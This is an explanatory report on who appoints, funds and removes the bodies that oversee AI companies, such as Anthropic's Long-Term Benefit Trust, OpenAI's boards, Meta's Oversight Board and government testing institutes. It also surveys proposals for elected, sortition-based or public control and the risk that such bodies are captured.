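# Democratic and community control of AI oversight bodies, and how votes to replace overseers can be captured

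## Who oversees AI today, and who chooses the overseers?

An AI oversight body monitors, judges or constrains the companies that develop AI, or the systems they build. Some of these bodies are boards, trusts or committees inside the companies. Governments run others, and a few are nonprofits that test models from outside. Their powers vary widely. The trust that oversees Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can dismiss company directors, whereas Britain's government institute depends on developers to submit their models for testing.

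Any of these overseers may come to serve the company they supervise instead of the public, because the company has money, inside knowledge and an interest in mild supervision. Someone must therefore be able to replace them, but the company can then target whoever holds that power. If it cannot sway the members of a board, it may find it easier to sway the people who pick them. Adding another layer of supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because the company can try to sway them too.

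Some proposals would let citizens, members or another large body of voters replace overseers, on the theory that a large group is harder to bribe or befriend than a committee. But most people ignore obscure elections, so a small organised group can decide them. No mass electorate has yet run an AI oversight body, so most of the evidence on such votes comes from internet registries, nonprofits, online platforms and blockchain organisations.

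### Basic concepts

An oversight body's overseers are the people who hold seats on it. Its electorate is the people or accounts entitled to vote on who the overseers are, and can be as small as five people or as large as a country. An oversight body is captured when it serves a narrow interest, often the one it oversees, instead of those its founders meant it to serve. This can happen without bribery, because overseers who rely on a company for information, money or their next job can drift towards its views in good faith.

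Voters may elect overseers, an outside authority may appoint them, or sitting overseers may choose their own colleagues and successors, which is called co-option. Sortition is selection by lottery, usually balanced so that the group mirrors a population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. In a citizens' assembly, people selected by sortition hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions.

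A recall is a vote to remove an overseer before their term ends. Entrenchment means that even a majority with good reason can hardly remove overseers. Some protection against removal is still useful, because it also shields an honest overseer from an angry company.

An invented oversight body with 50,000 members and nine overseers, called the example body from here on, helps explain the vocabulary of voting. If 5,000 members vote in an election, turnout (the share of the electorate that votes) is 10%. A quorum is the minimum participation a vote needs to be valid, and a quorum of 20%, or 10,000 members, would void that election. A member who cannot attend may sign a proxy, which authorises another member to cast the vote. Somebody who gathers 400 proxies controls a bloc, a set of votes cast together under common direction. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many voters through fake or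 duplicate identities, so 400 of the example body's members might be a single person with 400 email addresses. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body run by votes on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token held, so anyone who can buy tokens can buy votes.

### Boards, trusts and committees at the companies

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Foundation's own directors choose their successors. An earlier nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and lost its seats soon afterwards. A Safety and Security Committee of directors reviews the company's safety practices. A member of Meta's Oversight Board complains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the committee's decisions are not public.

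Further down the hierarchy, the company has more clearly controlled who the overseers are. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that decided which dangerous capabilities to report upwards. The chief executive appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, membership rotated yearly, and the published framework gave members no protection against removal. The board depended on this group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. OpenAI may have changed these rules since 2024, but the case shows that a board's independence does little to help it oversee a company if someone else chooses the people who brief it.

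Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most elaborate arrangement of this kind. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is a "purpose trust", so its trustees must pursue a stated purpose rather than serve particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, at first one of five and later a majority. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors became a majority when the drug-company executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

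Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the company's board picked the trust's first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected new trustees themselves, for one-year terms, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Recent members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

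Morley and colleagues see the trust's one-year term as a form of accountability, because fellow trustees re-evaluate each trustee often. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, list the term among the trust's weaknesses in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* and prefer fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. Both arguments have merit. A trustee who takes an unpopular stand faces a vote within a year. But the other trustees cast the votes, and Anthropic has only a right to give its view, so the short term makes trustees more dependent on one another than on the company.

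The trustees' powers also depend on what they can find out. They may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. They also receive advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples, based on a reading of the company's certificate of incorporation: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company can sue to enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no enforcer who would act for the general public.

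#### Who controls Anthropic's board after the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the listing created a second centre of power, the company's seven co-founders. A company they own holds a single Class F share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators before the sale. The share always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, drawing on the final prospectus, explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share and a majority normally decides, so four founders can settle most ordinary stockholder votes.

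Anthropic's board has seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors, the other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that one founder, the company's president Daniela Amodei, will sit on that committee. The trust can therefore fill three seats alone but will probably need the founders' agreement to fill a fourth and gain a majority. The founders can likewise fill three seats and will probably have a veto over the seventh.

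An overseer can also lose its board majority by delaying an appointment. In early October 2026, before the listing, the trust was entitled to four seats but had filled only three, because one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not yet named a replacement. That left three directors on each side, and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

#### Who can change the trust's powers

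The 2023 design could be amended in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this option has closed. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the design without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this last option as a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority grows as the trust's power grows.

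The exact thresholds remained unclear for three years. Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that the trust agreement was not public and that stockholders held "little-understood powers to override trust decisions". In October, loops searched the certificate of incorporation and found no such override, only a procedure for converting the Class T share that requires the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days before the filing.

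After going through the full text of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive a new class of stock, Class E, which votes only on "certain limited matters". If that reading is right, people who run the company or work for it have the final say over its overseers. There is a fair case for letting someone overrule the five trustees, since they would otherwise be entrenched, with nobody able to correct them. But the value of that power depends on who holds it, and here it belongs to the people the trust is meant to check.

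The balance may shift if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, the company would take back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and holders of ordinary Class A shares would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review decisions about which posts stay up. The board has no say over how Meta trains or releases AI models, so it is mainly a precedent for AI oversight. It has 21 members. According to a founding member writing in Just Security, Meta chose many of the first members, and the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

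The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 of these rulings and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. The board estimates that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. These figures come from insiders with an interest in the board's reputation, and "in part" can include very limited adoption. Still, they suggest that a body can rule against the company that funds it.

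### Governments, outside evaluators and the United Nations

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce. Their staff are public employees who work under ministers or political appointees, so voters can influence them indirectly, through general elections in which AI testing is one issue among hundreds.

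Companies can refuse to give such an institute access to their models, even though it is a public body. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The article also describes complaints about secrecy in Washington, where the administration had refused to publish its AI security framework and organisations from both left and right had asked for its release.

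Anthropic did promise "wide-ranging access" to a different examiner, an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The description fits METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Donations fund METR, and its own board and managers choose its people. A developer that can turn away one examiner and invite another has some power over who oversees it, even if it doesn't appoint anyone.

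The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appoints its 40 experts from a list that the Secretary-General draws up. The panel assesses research on AI's risks and benefits and has no authority over companies.

### The September 2026 pledges on outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems. Within hours, Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, recounts these pledges and argues that they fall short.

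Landemore and Tang's argument starts from the stag hunt, a parable in game theory. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, and hunters settle for it only when they stop trusting the others to stay. Landemore and Tang see AI developers and the governments in Washington and Beijing in the same position, because each would gain from a shared slowdown but fears being the only one to slow down. They lack assurance, which requires a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe.

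Evaluators with employee-like access could supply the verification. Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators can be the witness, because the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they judge against. The objection is about trust between rivals, so it would hold even if every evaluator were honest and competent. A rival has to consider that a lab might choose a lenient evaluator, drop a strict one, or set a threshold so high that nothing crosses it. Outside funding for the evaluators would leave all of those choices with the lab.

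Good access is still valuable because people who work inside a lab can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss. But much of its value depends on whether rivals believe the results. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will go ahead with the embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Who appoints, who removes and who pays

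The table gives the position in late 2026. A dash marks an unknown.

| Body | Who appoints members | For how long | Who can remove them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee | Sitting directors | — | Fellow directors | The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, after consulting Anthropic | One year | Fellow trustees, at the yearly vote. Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | Anthropic supplies resources |
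| Meta's Oversight Board | The board itself | Three years, renewable | The trustees who manage its funding, for misconduct | Meta, through a trust |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government department | No term of office | The department | UK taxpayers |
| US CAISI | The Department of Commerce | No term of office | The department | US taxpayers |
| METR | Its own board and managers | — | Its own board and managers | Donors |
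| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | — | — |

Every body in the table fills its seats by appointment or co-option, and none has its members chosen by a mass electorate. Co-option is common partly because people who think about oversight recommend it. Yoshino and Lemos want an oversight body to control its own membership, and the founding member writing in Just Security wants the body, not the company, to select new members from open nominations. Their reason is sound, because a company that cannot fill the seats loses its easiest way to capture the body. But a body that has already gone wrong will choose successors who suit it, and nobody outside can vote to stop it.

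Of the arrangements in the table, Anthropic's Class E stock comes closest to a broad membership vote, but all its holders work for the company being overseen.

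## What forms of public control have been proposed, and what has been tried?

In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that the organisation was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He did not say who could vote, what the board could decide or how voters could remove its members, and OpenAI never held such an election.

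More recent proposals answer some of these questions by giving the decision to elected lawmakers, to members or token holders, to people drawn by lot, or to anyone who wants to take part. They also differ on whether a company or government would have to obey the decision. This matters at least as much as the number of people involved, since a panel of 100 with the final say has more control than a billion users whose advice a company can ignore.

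### How much power a proposal transfers

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels, a scale that measures the transfer of power from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide alone, to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly. The idea comes from the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, which describe control passing step by step from a driver to a machine.

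The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people, but the scale works just as well for removing overseers. Suppose a foundation set up the example body and can dismiss its nine overseers.

| Level | What the democratic process does | A removal vote in the example body |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The foundation dismisses overseers without asking the members |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The foundation polls members when it likes, words the question itself and may ignore the answer |
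| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The members' vote removes an overseer unless the foundation vetoes it on grounds it published beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The foundation chooses whether to call a vote but must accept the result |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically under set conditions | A petition from 2,500 members forces a binding vote |
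| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | The members' own institutions decide how many signatures a petition needs and what quorum applies |

The step from L3 to L4 is especially important for oversight because at L3 the foundation must obey the result of any vote but can protect a friendly overseer by never calling one. At L5, a temporary majority could entrench the overseers it likes by raising the petition threshold from 2,500 signatures to 25,000. Ovadya and colleagues define L5 as a system of checks and balances between several bodies, which would make this harder.

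Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation that moves up the scale with a poor process may bind itself to a bad decision, so they add a list of quality tests. Some concern the process, such as whether it represents the population and withstands manipulation and low turnout. Others cover whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public knows about and accepts the process. If only 5,000 members of the example body vote, 2,501 can carry the motion. At L1 the result is a misleading poll that the foundation can disregard, but at L3 it can remove an honest overseer.

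The same organisation can have different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts and at L1 for its policy advice. They add that Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level shows that a company has given up power but not that the public has gained it.

They see the strongest case for handing over a decision when it affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Releasing a dangerous AI model would meet all of these conditions, but many everyday choices about a chatbot's tone would not.

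### Elected lawmakers and expert boards

Voters can already remove lawmakers, and in 2026 lawmakers began to regulate the people who test AI. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators in those companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

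Such laws give voters only indirect control over evaluators. Voters choose the lawmakers and the lawmakers set the standards, but the evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, objects that outside testers cannot change what a company does unless somebody has the tools to act on their findings. A September 2026 paper that Bogen co-wrote also warns of capture.

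Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a permanent board should decide what counts as a proper audit, because a fixed standard goes out of date too quickly. A standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had by then replaced the underlying model and added images. In early 2023 programmers also built AutoGPT, which ran several copies of a language model together to carry out projects with many steps, a use that no internal audit of the model had tested for.

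The proposed board would keep revising the standards and would have auditors examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, because problems such as tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the final model. Manheim and colleagues cite independent standards bodies in nuclear energy, aviation, accounting and drug safety, and argue that practices an industry sets for itself are especially prone to capture.

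The proposed board would work continuously with developers, auditors, governments and the public. That gives the public a voice, but most of the other participants have a professional stake in the outcome and are paid to attend. The board, rather than the company being tested, would choose the test, which is a clear improvement. But developers would also have a strong incentive to capture the board, since one lenient standard would help all of them at once.

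A more basic objection to new democratic bodies is that governments should simply regulate AI. Ovadya and colleagues consider regulation crucial but insufficient, because AI companies work across borders, have more of the relevant knowledge and can decide faster than a legislature, and because some governments are not very democratic themselves. This is a reasonable case for experiments inside companies, but participants would depend on information from the company whose power they are meant to limit.

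### Members, owners and token holders

A membership organisation could give voters more direct control, because members can elect its board. Some people in the effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI safety, have proposed electing the community's leaders. In Switzerland, PublicAI is building AI infrastructure as a consumer cooperative, a business that its customers own, according to One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. PublicAI's members control one AI provider but have no authority over other developers.

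One Project, an organisation that promotes economic democracy, would go further and give the public a governing stake in every large AI company. A public trust might hold the stake, or the stake might be a golden share, which typically carries a veto over certain decisions. Citizens would decide how to use the stake through participatory institutions that no government controls.

One Project supports this with the history of American broadcasting. Congress declared the airwaves public and made broadcasters "public trustees" with binding duties, but industry lobbying eroded those duties over several decades. One Project concludes that licensing is too easy to capture and that the public also needs power inside the companies. A public share would achieve little without a veto or voting rights comparable to those of the founders' single share in Anthropic, which is powerful only because of its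 special voting rights.

Token holders already have some power over evaluators on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work in its own token, TAO. Miners produce the work and validators score it. The network weights each validator's scores by the tokens behind that validator, and trims scores that lack the support of validators with about half of the total. Token holders can back a validator without running one, and move their tokens if they are unhappy with it.

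This works like a recall vote that is always open, and the result takes effect automatically because a validator who loses tokens loses influence over the scores. It is otherwise a poor model for public oversight. Validators mostly judge whether work is useful enough to earn payment, not whether a model is dangerous. A developer could also buy tokens and gain power over its own evaluators.

### Citizens drawn by lot

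Many of the more detailed proposals use sortition, which selects people by lot, instead of a mass vote. Supporters often begin with evidence that ordinary people can handle technical questions. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for splicing genes from one species into another. A review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, held months of hearings, then allowed the research under safeguards. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) presents the board as a model for AI and credits its clear rules with attracting biotechnology firms to the city.

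Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably had at least as much to do with that. The board's safeguards were also close to what the scientists had already recommended, so its main contribution may have been public acceptance. The comparison with the proposals for AI is limited, since city officials picked the members instead of drawing lots, and the recommendations gained legal force only because the elected city council adopted them.

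#### A witness to the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang's September 2026 essay proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They think rivals would believe its reports on the pace of AI development, but not those of evaluators chosen by the companies.

They see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument that the companies and American officials make against binding rules at home is that China might win if they slowed down. A witness whom both governments trusted would weaken that argument, so it could also help with the domestic race, even if it had no power to punish anyone.

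The proposal's main strength is that no company or government would choose the witnesses. But a group of citizens cannot inspect a model or a data centre, so it would have to rely on evaluators for its facts. Its testimony would be more credible than theirs only if it could question them, commission its own checks, or replace those it distrusted. Somebody would also have to run the lottery, pay for the meetings and select the expert speakers. The US and Chinese governments would each want assurance that the other had not influenced those choices or pressured members living under its rule.

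#### A council that chooses model constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" for the United States. A constitution here is a document of values and rules that a company trains its model to follow. The council would be a representative group of 100 people, randomly selected from across the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI.

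The council would select three constitutions from submissions rather than write its own. AI companies, universities and nonprofit research groups could submit texts, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would analyse the submissions and test how models behave under each one. A model would have to follow one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. Companies could refuse and give up that business, but Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks large private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

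For federal purchasing, this would come close to L4, because a new council would take over every two years and its choice would bind the government as a buyer. But the council's freedom would depend heavily on other people. Experts from government and industry would compile its training material, and CAISI would probably vet it. CAISI could also reconvene the members between councils and suggest amendments if AI advanced quickly. That is a sensible response to fast technical change, but it gives a government agency considerable influence over a body meant to represent the public. The companies would also have influence, because they would write some of the texts the council could choose.

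#### A global assembly with an expert staff

One Project wants a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should be for, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth it creates. A technical body of experts would turn these goals into enforceable standards and answer to the assemblies. Cities and states would hold their own assemblies on local matters such as data centres and public purchasing.

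GAIA's decisions would be binding, but existing governments would do most of the enforcing. They could withhold advanced chips, attach conditions to subsidies, or use regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. One Project argues that GAIA could work without China, because a few democratic states control the supply of the most advanced chips. The assembly would then depend on those few states, and a government that disliked a decision could decline to enforce it.

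One Project describes the recommendations of France's climate convention as binding, but many were not adopted. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, then immediately rejected three. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that more than 60% of the 149 proposals from the convention's 150 members became policy. That is a substantial result for an assembly. For advanced AI, the paper proposes oversight by several juries drawn by lot, with a "meta-jury" to settle conflicts between them.

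#### Assemblies that review other institutions

An assembly could also judge overseers without doing their daily work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether institutions had acted legitimately. A lay body is better suited to this review than to technical testing, because the question is whether officials kept to norms that the public shares. Somebody would still need the power to act on a finding of misconduct.

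Several groups are trying to bring such assemblies into international politics. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue for using a Global Citizens' Assembly to deliberate on AI, although the organisation then being set up would begin with climate change. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for member states. Both efforts would present citizens' views to governments, which could accept or ignore them.

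The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on sortition and deliberation. It argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring publics, the lasting groups through which people act together, than to assemblies that meet for a limited period. The argument is especially strong for oversight, because an overseer may drift towards a company's views over several years, after an assembly has disbanded. A union, party or membership organisation would still be there to notice and object.

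### Open consultations and public checks

Lotteries take time to organise, and some advocates think there may not be enough of it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had made an early case for sortition in AI policy. By August 2026 Landemore still preferred in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but thought that AI might develop too fast for them. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* therefore proposes to start with a quick consultation and improve on it later, in three tiers:

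- AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would summarise the answers by region and draft a statement of principles within months.
- Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies would take up the main issues, if possible alongside referendums. A concluding global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

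The first tier is attractive because it could reach so many people. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report roughly 900 million or more monthly users for their AI products, and no government or international body has comparable two-way contact with so many people. The drawback is that the companies would collect and summarise the public's views on how to restrain those same companies.

Landemore concedes much of this, including that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that a language model's summary can distort what they say. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all of them. The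 later tiers are meant to correct such errors, but would be worth little if the companies lost interest after the first.

No court could enforce the final text against governments or companies but, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, campaigners could cite it and violators would damage their reputations. Landemore also expects those who refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. Governments and companies control both, so some of the most powerful participants would have to punish others on the public's behalf.

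Members of the public could also check evaluators' work without voting. A company today may publish a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough to release, and let outside auditors examine it. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody else can confirm that the auditors tested the system people use, or that the published record of the test is complete. Tang wants outsiders to be able to replay the tests. The approach is based on the "reproducible build" in software, where anyone can compile a program from its source and compare its digital fingerprint with the official version's.

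Public replay has an advantage over voting because a single competent checker can expose a false result. A company with 10,000 fake accounts could win a poll, but the accounts would not help it make two fingerprints match. The public could not use replay to dismiss a careless evaluator, however, because replay would only supply evidence for some other body to act on.

### How overseers would leave office

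Few of these proposals seem to explain how the public could remove an overseer. The table shows what is known about the main designs, with a dash where something is unknown.

| Design | Who decides | Whether the decision binds | How overseers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's elected board | Voters in much of the world | — | — |
| AI Audit Standards Board | An independent board, with input from industry, governments and the public | — | — |
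| Bittensor | Token holders, through validators | Yes, automatically | Holders move their tokens |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | A representative global assembly | — | — |
| Frazier's council | 100 people drawn by lot | On companies that want federal contracts | Two-year terms end |
| One Project's GAIA | Citizens' assemblies, with an expert body | Yes, if governments enforce it | No stated procedure for dismissing the experts |
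| Landemore's consultation | Chatbot users, then assemblies | Only through reputation and political pressure | It creates no permanent overseers |

Most designs based on sortition need a removal rule less than an elected board does, because each member serves a limited term, cannot seek re-election, and is one of many. A company that won over one of Frazier's 100 council members would gain a single vote for at most two years.

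The permanent staff are a more serious worry, because members of the public who have just learned how AI works will rely on them for briefings, and the staff stay when the members leave. GAIA's experts would decide what a goal such as "no unacceptable risk" means in practice, so an assembly could have the final word on every question of principle and still lose control of how its decisions are applied. A company would therefore gain more from influencing the experts than from influencing an assembly. One Project makes the experts accountable to the assemblies but does not describe how an assembly could dismiss them.

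### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta tried

Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies until 2012, but AI companies' experiments with public input have been consultations. The three best known asked people how products should behave, but none asked who should oversee the company.

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in 2023. It chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop a way of gathering public views on a subject OpenAI had set, the rules for AI systems. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, explained in a conversation with Tang published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could settle AI policy by deliberating. The teams produced prototypes, but OpenAI was not obliged to adopt their methods or the views they collected.

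Anthropic's experiment that year came closer to changing a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people accept or reject short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the resulting constitution.

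Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, which suggests that public input can improve a model as well as make it more acceptable. But the effect on Anthropic's products was small. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause from the public's text in training a model that it released. They place the exercise at L1 because the organisers had framed the question and Anthropic decided what to keep.

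Meta held the largest of these exercises, a Community Forum, in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual-reality spaces. They answered a survey before and after reading briefing material, talking in small online groups and questioning experts, so that the organisers could see how discussion had changed their opinions. Meta ran two more Community Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, on subjects such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

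Meta chose the topics, and the results informed its policies but did not bind it. Ovadya and colleagues place the forums at L1, the same level as the Oversight Board, although only the forums were designed to be representative. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which makes the modest rating more credible.

### Whether the trials changed anything

Some of the sharpest criticisms come from people who helped run the exercises. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme, writes that the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its models in January 2026, a small internal team had again written it, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. Anthropic had by then used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but those users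 had no say over the constitution's text.

Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's forums, recalls in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that organisations treated many of the early initiatives as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) responds to news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines. In it, Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that helped run the forums, complains that a small group still sets the rules for AI behind closed doors. Meta had by then held three forums, two of them on AI, so the complaint is strong evidence that a company can consult the public repeatedly without opening up its ordinary decision-making.

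Public participation without real influence is a problem older than AI. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, examines online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. It warns that such platforms can attract many participants but give them no real influence unless an institution commits to using the results.

The organisers showed that thousands of people in dozens of countries can discuss a technical subject in a structured way. Rose adds that Meta's work with Stanford has grown into a joint effort by several companies, and that public bodies have begun to hold their own exercises, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah. Rose also argues that participation builds trust, and cites Tang's figures for Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Those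 figures are weak evidence that digital participation raised trust, because Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well.

Polls suggest some public demand for more say over AI. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping" to set AI rules. Rose cites another, in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. Both results are consistent with people wanting to be consulted and wanting experts whom the companies don't control. Neither shows that people want to elect the overseers, or that they would vote if they could.

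Ovadya and colleagues defend the early trials as practice, arguing that organisations and the public both need experience and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They also think companies have their own reasons to share power, since losing public trust or being forcibly broken up could be worse for them than sharing it. But a company can gain much of the goodwill at L1 while keeping all of its power, so it has little reason to go further unless somebody presses it.

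The next step can be small. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's experiment might have counted as L2 if the company had fixed its criteria for editing, accepting and rejecting the public's principles before it saw them. The company could still have refused a principle it thought dangerous, but outsiders could have checked whether the refusal followed those criteria.

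## Should overseers be elected, appointed or drawn by lot?

Better consultation would tell a company what the public wants, but overseers would still have to check whether it complies. Voters could elect these overseers, officials or sitting overseers could appoint them, or a lottery could pick them.

The choice involves a trade-off between accountability and independence. Overseers who can lose their jobs over bad decisions have a reason to work hard and refuse favours, but they may also be afraid to make a correct decision that is unpopular. Independence from voters removes that fear. It doesn't guarantee independence from the company, though, and the company may find it especially easy to befriend an overseer who answers to nobody.

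### The case for election

Supporters of election argue that overseers tend to start favouring the companies they supervise, that the people affected can notice this, and that the threat of losing their seats keeps most overseers honest.

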